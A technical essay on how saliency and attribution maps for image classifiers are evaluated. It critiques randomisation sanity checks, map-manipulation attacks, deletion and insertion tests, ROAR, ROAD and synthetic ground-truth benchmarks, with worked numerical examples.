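*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomisation test the bare minimum for any explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate the need for it with a CNN that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. They found that its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights, though the bug may have contributed to this. If the two maps really are the same, a doctor cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything about bones.

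But a method can pass and still be completely wrong. If we reverse the ranking of any method that passes, so that the most important pixel becomes the least important, the rank correlation between any two of its maps stays the same. The reversed method therefore passes equally well, even though every one of its maps would direct the viewer to the pixels that matter least.

Researchers have nevertheless promoted their methods from early on by saying that they pass the sanity checks, as in the title of *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019). *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports low correlations after randomisation as evidence that its maps depend strongly on the model, which is a fair use of the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which is about a transformer, goes further and uses passing the test to support the claim that the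 highlighted regions are what the model sees.

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, apply Grad-CAM to a small CNN that recognises 38 hand signs. They write that the maps, together with a weight-randomisation check and deletion and insertion tests, confirm that the predictions depend on the signing hand. The randomisation check adds little to that conclusion, because it can show that the learned weights affect the map, but a network that relied on the background could also pass it. Evidence that the network uses the hand has to come from the deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore parts of the image.

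### Redrawing a map while the prediction stays the same

Other researchers tried the opposite experiment and looked for ways to change the map without changing the prediction. In 2017, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou searched for small changes to an image that kept the predicted class but moved the highlighted pixels. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues steered the map towards a picture of their choice, using changes that Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe as nearly imperceptible. Heo, Joo and Moon altered the weights instead. They trained the network further to produce misleading maps while keeping its accuracy. In general terms, an attack on an image x looks for a small change δ that minimises

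distance(map of x + δ, target map) + c × distance(F(x + δ), F(x))

The first term redraws the map, the second keeps the output F where it was, and c sets the balance between them.

Such changes exist because a function can stay almost level while its slope varies greatly. Let the score be F(x) = 0.001 × sin(1000x), where x is the brightness of one pixel. The score stays within 0.001 of zero, but its slope is 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 0.00314. These two points are less than one step apart on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The gradient is correct at both points, so the problem lies in the shape of the network's function and in treating the slope at one point as the pixel's importance.

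Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to this geometry and proposed smoothing it. A ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. Softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, can be written as ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, and its slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525 as z goes from −0.01 to 0.01. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that replacing ReLU with Softplus, and max pooling with a smoother alternative, also lowered the maps' infidelity, a measure of how badly they predict the effect of small changes to the input. But Softplus gives 0.07 at z = 0, where ReLU gives 0, so the smoothed network computes a slightly different function. If someone smooths the network only to draw the map, the map doesn't explain the original network, which still makes the predictions.

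Other manipulations need no sharp bends. Sixt and colleagues cite work by Viering and others, who changed Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily by slightly modifying the architecture. The earlier network with pooling shows how this could work. Its map was [[1, 0], [0, 2]], which adds up to the logit of 3. We could add two channels that contribute the same amounts for every photograph, one adding 8 at the top right and the other adding −2 at each of the four positions. The additions cancel, so every prediction stays the same, but the map becomes [[−1, 6], [−2, 0]]. Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero, which leaves a single bright spot at the top right. Before that step, each number was its position's correct contribution to the logit, but the spot appears for every photograph and doesn't help distinguish a cat from a dog.

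Sometimes the flaw is in the explanation method itself. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a proposal by Kindermans and others that harmless transformations of the input should not affect the map. Suppose that software stores black as 1 instead of 0 and the first layer subtracts the 1, so the network's output for every photograph stays the same. For a black pixel with a gradient of 2, gradient × input still rises from 2 × 0 = 0 to 2 × 1 = 2, only because the software stores the image differently.

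When someone changes the weights, as Heo and colleagues did, it is harder to say what went wrong. The retrained network may actually use different parts of the image, even if its accuracy is the same, and so may a pruned one. Suppose that one border pixel is black in every photograph, and someone adds 100 times its brightness to the score. No prediction on these photographs changes, but the gradient at that pixel rises by 100. The new gradient is correct, since brightening the pixel would raise the score, but it is irrelevant to anyone who will only ever show the network photographs with a black border. Whether the map misleads therefore depends on which images its user has in mind.

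A map that barely changes under manipulation may not depend on the network's decision. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda, which caused VGG-16 to classify it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

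## Experiments that remove or restore parts of the image

A map can change whenever the network changes and still mark the wrong pixels. To test whether the marked pixels matter, researchers keep the network fixed and alter the image. If the network's score depends on the highlighted regions, removing them should lower it quickly, and restoring them to an empty image should raise it quickly. However, the removed regions have to be filled with something, and the fill can also affect the score.

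### Deletion, insertion and the AOPC

In the deletion test, software sorts the pixels from most to least important according to the map, replaces them in that order with a reference value such as black, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in the same order. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018 together with RISE. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write them as averages over N steps, where f is the confidence:

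deletion = (1/N) Σₖ f(image without its top k pixels)

insertion = (1/N) Σₖ f(reference image with the top k pixels restored)

Each average is the area under a curve of confidence against the share of pixels changed. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Here is a deletion test in steps of 25%:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
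| Order given by the map | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

With so few steps, joining the points with straight lines is more accurate. For the map's order, the average confidence in the four intervals is 0.65, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, which gives an area of 0.30. For the random order, the averages are 0.85, 0.70, 0.45 and 0.20, which gives 0.55. The map's area means little without the random order for comparison, because some networks lose confidence quickly no matter which parts of the image are removed.

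An older measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It averages the drop in the score instead of the score that remains, over L removals and over all the test images:

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(original image) − f(image after k removals)], for k = 0 to L

In the example, the map's order gives (0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.56 and the random order gives 0.36. A higher value is better on this measure. Samek and his co-authors replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. They tested 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets, and LRP had a larger AOPC than the deconvnet and the plain gradient on each. On SUN397, a collection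 of scenes, the gradient did worse than a random order.

AOPC is a poor way to compare networks, because a network that starts with a confidence of 0.5 can lose at most 0.5. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with a network's performance as the network trained on small photographs, and suggested that heatmaps might help to assess networks. Some of that rise may reflect the network's growing confidence.

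Deletion, insertion and AOPC depend only on how a map ranks the pixels. A map with the values 3, 2 and 1 gets the same result as one with the values 100, 2 and 1, so these tests cannot check a claim that one region accounts for a fifth of the score. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collects ten measures of faithfulness, six of which use only the ranking. The other four remove many different sets of pixels and correlate the summed importance of each set with the change in the output.

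### Damage done by the mask

If a network's confidence in "dog" drops sharply after black squares cover a dog's face, the face may have been important, or the network may have responded to the squares as if they were another object. Photographs in the training set rarely contain black squares, so the altered image is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the training images.

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, measured how badly this can distort the tests. They compared 14 explanation methods and two controls, a map of random noise and an edge detector that ignores the network. They used 15 combinations of five CNNs and three datasets (ImageNet, photographs of pets and chest X-rays). The table gives average areas for some of the maps. Its last column is for their own replacement test, which changes pixels only imperceptibly.

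| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion into black | Insertion into blur | Imperceptible changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.310 | 0.694 | 0.786 | 0.477 |
| Plain gradient | 0.293 | 0.371 | 0.638 | 0.544 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.295 | 0.561 | 0.707 | 0.562 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.295 | 0.532 | 0.712 | 0.488 |
| Edge detector | 0.332 | 0.401 | 0.564 | 0.315 |
| Random noise | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.528 | 0.281 |

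Random noise scored slightly better than Grad-CAM on deletion. The gap of 0.008 is tiny compared with the variation between networks and datasets, but any useful map should score far better than noise. The noise map ranked last in only 2 of the 15 combinations on deletion, compared with 11 on insertion into black and 12 on insertion into blur.

The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much the results of a deletion test depend on what replaces the deleted parts of the image. They ran the same test four times, changing only the replacement. Their model is a vision transformer, so the numbers do not carry over to CNNs. The "black" replacement is a value darker than anything in the test scans.

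| What replaced each patch | Random order | Range for the explanation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346–0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332–0.383 |
| Darkest value in the same scan | 0.476 | 0.323–0.388 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336–0.447 |

Under black masking, the methods were practically indistinguishable from a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The classifier chooses among three classes, so an average confidence of about 0.35 is close to guessing. The black patches probably ruined the prediction almost at once, in whatever order they arrived. With attention masking, which leaves the chosen patches out of the transformer's computation altogether, every method did clearly better than random. (For one method, GMAR, the paper gives two different results under attention masking, about 0.41 and 0.45. The range in the table includes the higher one.)

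The best-performing method also depended on the type of masking. Gradient Attention Rollout, a transformer method, did best under black masking, Grad-CAM did best with white or the darkest value, and the two tied under attention masking. When Poolpol and colleagues counted only the first 30% of the patches, Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead again.

Attention masking has no equivalent in an ordinary CNN, because a convolutional filter needs a number at every position it multiplies. Still, the third row is encouraging, because an ordinary replacement value distinguished the methods from chance once it was within the scan's range.

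### Retraining the network

In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed, a researcher computes a map for every training image, replaces the most important pixels with a fixed value, and trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network's training data includes the masks, a fall in its accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. According to Poolpol and colleagues, several explanation methods were close to random under this test.

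ROAR takes a lot of computation, since comparing ten methods at five levels of removal requires 50 rounds of training. More seriously, it tests a new network rather than the one the map explains. Suppose again that two clues, *a* and *b*, always appear together, and that the original network uses only *a*. A faithful map marks *a*. After someone removes *a* from all the images, the new network learns to use *b* and stays accurate, so the correct map scores poorly under ROAR. ROAR measures how much information about the class remains in the images, which does not necessarily show what the original network used.

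The shape of a mask can also reveal the image's class. If the map traces a boat and software paints that area black, a retrained network can learn to recognise the boat-shaped hole.

### Filling the gaps from their surroundings

ROAD (remove and debias) avoids retraining. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the edge of the mask hard to detect. For example, a missing pixel between neighbours of 0.2 and 0.4 becomes roughly 0.3.

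Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, object that such a reconstruction can preserve the information the test is meant to remove. If scattered pixels are missing from a zebra's coat, filling them in from their neighbours largely restores the stripes and the network's confidence stays high, whereas a large hole in the same coat becomes a grey smear. Speckled maps may therefore score worse than compact ones, even if both mark pixels that matter. Some researchers fill the gaps with generative models instead, but those models need training, and the patches they generate may contain new evidence for or against the class.

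### Changing pixels imperceptibly

Nieradzik and colleagues remove nothing. They use an adversarial attack, which is a tiny change to an image designed to make the network misclassify it. Their attack raises or lowers every pixel value by one step on the usual scale of 256, in whichever direction increases the network's loss L, its error on the original class:

δᵢ = (1/255) × sign(∂L/∂xᵢ)

The test starts with the fully altered image and undoes the changes in the order given by the map. If the map is good, the original confidence returns quickly. The image looks the same throughout. The test leaves out images on which the attack fails.

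This test ranked random noise last and the edge detector second to last in all 15 combinations. Confidence also rose or stayed level at 97% of the steps, compared with about 65% for ordinary insertion. A fall in confidence during insertion doesn't always mean the image is distorted, though Nieradzik and his co-authors treat it as a sign of distortion because they hold that revealing more of a photograph should never remove information. In the photograph with a Pomeranian and a tennis ball, for example, restoring the ball could lower the probability of "pomeranian" by adding evidence for "tennis ball".

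They also used Kendall's τ to check whether each test ranked the methods similarly across networks and datasets. For two rankings, τ is the number of pairs of methods in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of three methods differ on one pair, τ is (2 − 1)/3 = ⅓. The average τ was 0.466 for the adversarial test and 0.236 for deletion.

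Consistent results are only limited evidence that these experiments measure faithfulness. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) borrows a distinction from psychological testing, where a reliable test gives consistent results and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. For example, a test that ranked explanation methods alphabetically would give the same ranking every time without measuring their faithfulness.

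The adversarial test has a bias that its consistency cannot reveal. For very small changes, the loss of the altered image is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + (1/255) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Undoing the change at pixel i therefore lowers the loss by about |∂L/∂xᵢ|/255, so the best order restores the pixels with the largest gradients first. This nearly guarantees that gradient maps will score highest, and they did, with 0.562 for SmoothGrad and 0.544 for the plain gradient. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map currently available. It may be the best at predicting the effect of imperceptible changes, but whether the network needs the dog's face depends on the effect of a much larger change. When Binder and colleagues blurred whole regions instead, the plain gradient was among the weaker methods.

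The test in *EvalAttAI* (2023) also favors maps that resemble the gradient. It changes each pixel by 0.1 times its importance in the map and treats the map that lowers accuracy most as the most faithful. For small changes of a given total size, a map proportional to the gradient has the largest effect on the output.

Adversarial information masking (AIM) makes the attack more like an ordinary deletion test. Hsieh and colleagues first build an adversarial copy of the image in several small steps. They then copy its pixels into the original, once from most to least important and once in the reverse order, and compare the network's two accuracy curves. A faithful map should produce a wide gap between the curves.

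They also tested the masks on a random map, for which the gap between the two curves should be zero. AIM generally came closer to zero than black masking or a version of ROAD. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the top and bottom of a random ranking are both random sets of pixels, so the curves should coincide on average for any mask, even a bad one. Any remaining gap is due to chance.

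The other check was whether the methods ranked in the same order on both curves. AIM had the highest agreement in 30 of 48 settings, but most of those involved sound or brain recordings. In the 9 image settings, AIM had the highest agreement in 5 and the version of ROAD had the highest in the other 4.

On images, Smooth Grad-CAM++, a noise-averaged relative of Grad-CAM, ranked first when Hsieh and colleagues used AIM, and Grad-CAM ranked first when they used either of the other masks. In the examples they show, the plain gradient is the least faithful method under AIM. Nieradzik and colleagues, whose test also relies on adversarial pixels, had ranked the plain gradient second of 14 methods and Smooth Grad-CAM++ eleventh. The two tests differ in several details. For example, AIM uses accuracy instead of confidence and covers only the first half of the pixels. But two versions of the same idea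 should not produce nearly opposite rankings if both measure faithfulness.

### When a map passes insertion and fails deletion

Deletion and insertion tests disagreed clearly on a small CNN for recognising crop diseases. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained the network on 12 classes of healthy and diseased radish, potato and pointed gourd, and it classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. They ran both tests on 200 images.

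| Order | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.932 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.925 | 0.340 |
| Random | 0.902 | 0.225 |

Both maps did better than the random order on insertion and worse on deletion. Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over. Removing one compact region therefore leaves plenty of evidence elsewhere, much as covering either patch leaves max(a, b) unchanged.

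Redundancy explains why the maps did not do well on deletion, but not why a random order did better. The shape of the removed area helps explain that. Suppose the leaf consists of ten equally diseased patches, and the network recognises the disease as long as at least one patch keeps 70% of its pixels. Removing one patch after another has no effect until 93% of the pixels are gone, when the last patch falls below 70%. Removing scattered pixels damages all ten patches at once, so the prediction fails when 30% are gone. In the insertion test, the patch-by-patch order succeeds after restoring 7% of the pixels and the scattered order after 70%.

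| Order | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Patch by patch | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Scattered pixels | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The patch-by-patch order scores better on insertion and worse on deletion, just as Grad-CAM did. All ten patches matter equally here, so neither order reflects importance. A compact map of the wrong region could outscore scattered pixels on insertion for the same reason, and a fairer control would remove random patches about as large as the regions in the map. The same effect may explain some of Nieradzik and colleagues' results. The speckled plain gradient did slightly better than the compact Grad-CAM on deletion but far worse on insertion into black, where even the edge detector outscored the gradient.

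The random scores on the leaves also suggest that the deletion and insertion tests filled missing pixels differently. With the same filling, random deletion and random insertion produce the same kinds of images in reverse order, so their areas should be about equal. Nieradzik and colleagues got 0.302 for both with black, and Poolpol and colleagues got 0.512 for deletion and 0.505 for insertion with attention masking. On the leaves, the areas are 0.225 for deletion and 0.902 for insertion. Mandal and colleagues mention only a blurred reference image, but they probably used a different one for deletion, which could account for part of the disagreement.

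They consider insertion the more informative test for such images. They may be right, but it is also the test their maps passed. The deletion result casts doubt on their conclusion that Grad-CAM shows the predictions depend on the diseased parts of the leaf, because removing the highlighted pixels left the network more confident than removing random ones did.

Sometimes no map can do best on both tests, even with perfect knowledge of the network. Suppose a photograph shows two boats, and the network must detect both the hull and the sail of at least one. If one boat has hull a and sail b, and the other has hull c and sail d, the score is f = max(min(a, b), min(c, d)). The areas below come from removing or restoring one part at a time.

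| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.625 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |
| a, c, b, d | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.375 |

Damaging both boats destroys the prediction fastest, but completing one boat restores it fastest, so the best order for deletion is the worst for insertion. A good test therefore may not show the agreement between the two removal orders that Hsieh and colleagues count in favour of a mask.

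In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) compared maps across a range of methods and measures. They concluded that the existing tests do not allow a fair or meaningful comparison, because each contains implicit assumptions. The boats illustrate one such assumption, that a single order of importance exists. A test can still give a useful answer to a specific question, such as whether a region is enough by itself, if the researcher chose that question in advance, but the result is not a valid general grade for the map.

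### Why this class and not that one

Zhang and colleagues also complain that the maps show too little about how classes relate. Deletion and insertion have the same limitation because they follow the score of only one class. Someone looking at a photograph of a sports car may want to know why the network did not classify it as "convertible". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose four measures for such questions, all based on removing the pixels that a map ranks highest.

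| Question | Measure | Desired effect of the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Contrastive contrastivity score (CCS) | A wide gap between the two probabilities |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | Class group contrastivity (CGC) | "Sports car" falls and the other cars rise |
| Why a car? | Pointwise group score (PGS) | All kinds of car fall |
| Why a car and not a truck? | Contrastive group score (CGS) | Cars fall and trucks rise |

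If A is the predicted class and B the alternative, CCS uses a map of the evidence that favours B over A. It removes 10% to 90% of the image in the order given by the map and computes the area under the gap f_A − f_B. For example, if "sports car" starts at 0.6 and "convertible" at 0.3, and removing the evidence for "convertible" changes these to 0.7 and 0.1, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.6. But the gap was already 0.3 with nothing removed, so a map that does nothing useful can still get a positive score. Removing parts of the image in random order would show how much of a score does not depend on the map, but the main results do not include this baseline.

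Elisha and colleagues tested ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and two transformers. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network, scored best on all four measures. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its CCS was 25.1, compared with 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for Integrated Gradients. They used a black mask by default but report similar trends with blur and noise.

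Several of the same researchers had designed IIA in 2023. It ranked third on an older contrastive measure, CDROP, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. The researchers take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, since IIA's maps look focused and pick out differences between classes. This amounts to judging a test of faithfulness by how plausible the maps look. Their criticism of how CDROP processes the maps may well be correct, but it would be more convincing if it did not depend on an assumption about which method should rank first.

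They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because PGS and CGS are generally higher than CCS and CGC. But the four measures average different quantities, so comparing their values directly does not show this.

### Maps trained to score well

Once a test has become standard, researchers can train a network to produce maps that do well on it. Schinagl and colleagues do this for deletion and insertion. The main obstacle is that training needs gradients, and sorting pixels has none that are useful. A tiny change to a map either leaves the order as it was or suddenly swaps two pixels. They therefore use a soft ranking in which a region can belong, say, 80% to the top k. Their explainer, a second network that draws the maps, then learns to minimise

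deletion area − insertion area + a penalty for isolated bright pixels

They warn that training on single pixels could teach the explainer to exploit fine artefacts to which the classifier is vulnerable. To reduce this risk, they rank squares in grids that vary randomly from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28. They tested the explainer on transformers, where it did best on what it was trained to do. On one ImageNet classifier, its deletion area was 0.138, compared with 0.142 for TIS, a method that removes subsets of patches, and 0.286 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion area was 0.611, behind the 0.638 of TIS. Three additional training steps on each test image improved the deletion area to 0.122 and the insertion area to 0.649, ahead of both other methods.

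A better check is a measure that the explainer was not trained on. One such measure multiplies the image by the map and records the average percentage drop in confidence. The explainer's drop was 15.9%, or 12.5% after the additional steps, compared with 11.2% for TIS. Its maps therefore remain competitive but no longer lead. This measure also has a weakness, since a map that equals 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect drop of 0%.

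DeepFaith trains an explainer to score well on ten measures at once. Guo and colleagues run 14 existing methods on each image, keep only the maps that pass a threshold on all ten measures, and train the explainer to imitate them. Later in training, they increasingly reward maps whose summed importance correlates with the change in the output. They evaluate the explainer on the same ten measures. Its average rank among 15 methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50 was 3.3, followed by LRP at 4.5 and Integrated Gradients at 5.4.

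They support the approach with a theorem that a single map can be optimal on all ten measures. But the theorem assumes that some map correctly orders the effects of removing any two sets of pixels, and no map can do this for the two boats. Removing a and b has no effect, while removing a and c destroys the prediction, so the map must give c a higher importance than b. But removing c and d has no effect either, while removing b and d destroys the prediction, so the map must also give b a higher importance than c.

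Both explainers draw a map without running the classifier, unless the user of Schinagl and colleagues' method chooses the additional steps. This makes them fast, but replacing the classifier's weights with random numbers would not change the maps until the explainer was retrained. Each explainer is therefore valid only for the exact network it was trained on, and a user cannot tell from the map that the network has changed.

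A low deletion area is still a correct measurement when an explainer was trained to achieve it, because removing those pixels with that filling did lower the confidence. But such training makes the measurement weaker evidence of what the network used in the intact photograph. Inception v3 can stay confident when given only a small share of an image's pixels, often along the borders. An explainer trained only on insertion could learn to mark such pixels and get an excellent score. Its maps would correctly show which pixels are enough for the network when the rest of the image is blank, but in the full photograph the network may rely mostly on the object in the middle. Schinagl and colleagues describe deletion and insertion as proxies that are sensitive to the choice of reference image, so they average their results over black, grey and blurred references.

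## Experiments where the right answer is known or measured separately

When removing pixels lowers a network's score, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing evidence or the damage to the picture. Some researchers avoid this problem by building images or networks for which they know in advance what matters. Others compare explanation maps with regions that people have marked, such as tumours. This is easier, but it tests faithfulness only if the network uses those regions.

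### Finding the right object in a crowded scene

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 coloured shapes on a grey surface, paired with questions such as what material the only tiny cyan sphere is made of. A good map for that question should mark the sphere and leave the other shapes dark. The network combines a small CNN with a module that processes the question, and it answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly.

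Their main score is relevance mass accuracy (RMA):

RMA = importance inside the correct region / importance in the whole image

A map with 6 units of importance on the sphere, 3 on other shapes and 1 on the background scores 0.6. The table gives average scores, first with only the target object as the correct region and then with all the objects.

| Method | The object in question | Any object |
|---|---|---|
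| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM's low score probably comes from the design of this network. The convolutional layers process the scene before the question comes in, and only later layers pick out the sphere. The information about which object matters is therefore in the gradient at each position, and Grad-CAM loses it by averaging the gradients across positions. In an ordinary ResNet, this averaging changes nothing, so there is no reason to expect the same failure. Grad-CAM's coarse grid is also poorly suited to small shapes, and its score rose to 0.29 for large ones.

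The ranking nearly reverses that of the randomisation test, which Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomising a network is too far removed from the actual prediction to be a good way of ranking methods. They also saw no sign of the problem Sixt and colleagues had found, that LRP ignores the upper layers, and suggest that it may appear only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer one.

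The results can be reconciled more simply, because the benchmark only tests maps for the answer that the network gave. The version of LRP that did best here uses α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers, the same rule that gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. When the question changes, different units respond, so the map moves to another object and LRP scores well. But the benchmark does not compare the maps for "metal" and "rubber" on the same question, and they could be identical. The high score is good evidence that LRP finds the object the network used, but not that it explains why the network chose one answer over another.

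The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and kept the one that scored highest. This selection isn't possible for an ordinary photograph, which has no correct answer to score against. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline of the training images' average colour, but only 0.27 with the usual black baseline. The team also tried ten ways of combining each pixel's three colour-channel importance values into one, and the best for RMA involved squaring. If one pixel inside the region has importance 3 and one outside has importance 1, squaring raises the RMA from 0.75 to 0.9 without changing the order of the pixels.

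### Birds with removable parts

Even if a map marks the right object, the network may have used only part of it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The researchers can render the same scene again without the beak, which leaves no hole or grey square. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so these pictures are not out of distribution. They treat the drop in the logit when a part is removed as that part's true importance.

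They then compare the order of the five parts in the map with the measured order, using the rank correlation ρ:

correctness = ½ + ρ/2, averaged over the test images

A perfect order scores 1 and random orders average 0.5. If a map swaps the two most important parts and gets the rest right, ρ is 0.9 and the score is 0.95.

Across 24 combinations of network and explanation method, some of which used transformers, every method was weak on correctness. The maps tended to mark the important parts but did not reliably show which of them mattered more. The ranking of the methods also changed from one network to another, and methods that work on any network did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50.

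Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be at fault, or that one number per part may be too simple to describe the network. Redundancy makes the second possibility plausible. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so fewer than five parts can be enough to identify a bird. If either the beak or the tail is enough, removing just one of them barely changes the network's output, and both have a measured importance close to zero. A map that marks them then gets a poor score even though the network uses them. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that measuring importance by removing single parts assumes that the network processes each part separately.

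They believe their findings carry over to real data because several agree with earlier work, but they still recommend testing on natural images. Adding real backgrounds and textured parts hardly changed the results, because the networks learned to ignore these additions. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the rendering, but in ordinary photographs networks often do rely on the background.

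*AttributionLab* (2023) also uses fully synthetic settings and acknowledges that they may seem primitive compared with real data. It recommends them as a laboratory check before relying on a method. I think failing in a simple setting is a reason to distrust a method, but succeeding there is only weak evidence that it will work in harder ones.

### Grids in which only one photograph counts

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, kept real photographs and changed the network's connections instead. They started from the grid pointing game, which arranges four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and measures the share of a map's positive importance that falls on the photograph of the chosen class. A uniform map scores ¼. However, all four photographs can affect the output. If two show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the network's score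 for the first dog's breed, and a map that marks both would be faithful but score lower in the game.

In the DiFull test, the network processes four photographs in a two-by-two grid separately and computes the class score from only one of them. The other three cannot affect the score, so any importance a method assigns to them is an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to catch methods that mark everything resembling that class.

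Grad-CAM marked both. Suppose that one channel responds with 4 to each of the two matching photographs, and that the logit uses only the top-left response, with a weight of 1:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation × average gradient (Grad-CAM) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation × own gradient | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

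Grad-CAM assigns half of its importance to a photograph that has no effect on the network's output. The cause is again the averaging of gradients, so Grad-CAM does not fail this way on an ordinary ResNet either.

The gradient methods, including Guided Backpropagation, scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this was nearly guaranteed because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is zero. In the connected grid, their pixel-level maps spread almost evenly over the four photographs. RISE did poorly in every setting because a random mask that reveals the right photograph usually reveals parts of the others too.

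In ordinary networks, much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage over pixel methods may come from using a late layer and a coarse grid. Grad-CAM explains only the last steps of the network, while pixel methods explain all of them. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to the last convolutional layer, both localised about as well as Grad-CAM in the connected grid. Blurring the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients also improved its localisation, and on VGG-11 it raised the rank correlation between the method's localisation scores and Grad-CAM's from 0.34 to 0.80.

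Rao and colleagues also tried a less artificial version, DiPart, in which the photographs can affect one another near their shared borders. The results were very similar, and *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports the same for VGG-19 and ResNet-152. None of these grids can test whether an explanation highlights the parts of the correct photograph that matter, since nobody knows which parts do.

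### Networks trained to use a shortcut

People often hope that maps will show when a network relies on a clue it should not use, such as a hospital's watermark. Researchers can test this by planting such a clue, but a network may ignore a watermark even if the watermark predicts the class perfectly. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) therefore first reassigns the labels to weaken the link between the original content and the class, then adds a clue that predicts the new labels. With two equally common classes and completely random labels, a network that ignores the clue would average 50% accuracy on new images. A network that reaches 95% must be using the clue, so a faithful map should mark the pixels that the clue changed.

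This guarantee makes the network unusual, because the original image content is nearly useless to it. An ordinary network may combine the watermark with real signs of disease, and a method that finds the watermark when it is the only useful clue may miss it when the network also uses others. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) requires only that a feature matter more to one network than to another, and then compares the two networks' maps. Some methods were more likely than others to mark features that mattered little.

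*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted background cues in a task of telling birds from dogs. The maps could reveal the network's reliance on the background, but they were little help in finding mislabelled training images, because an image's map looked similar whether the network had trained on the correct label or a wrong one. As with shuffled labels, this does not necessarily mean the maps were unfaithful, since the network may use the animal's features to memorise a wrong label.

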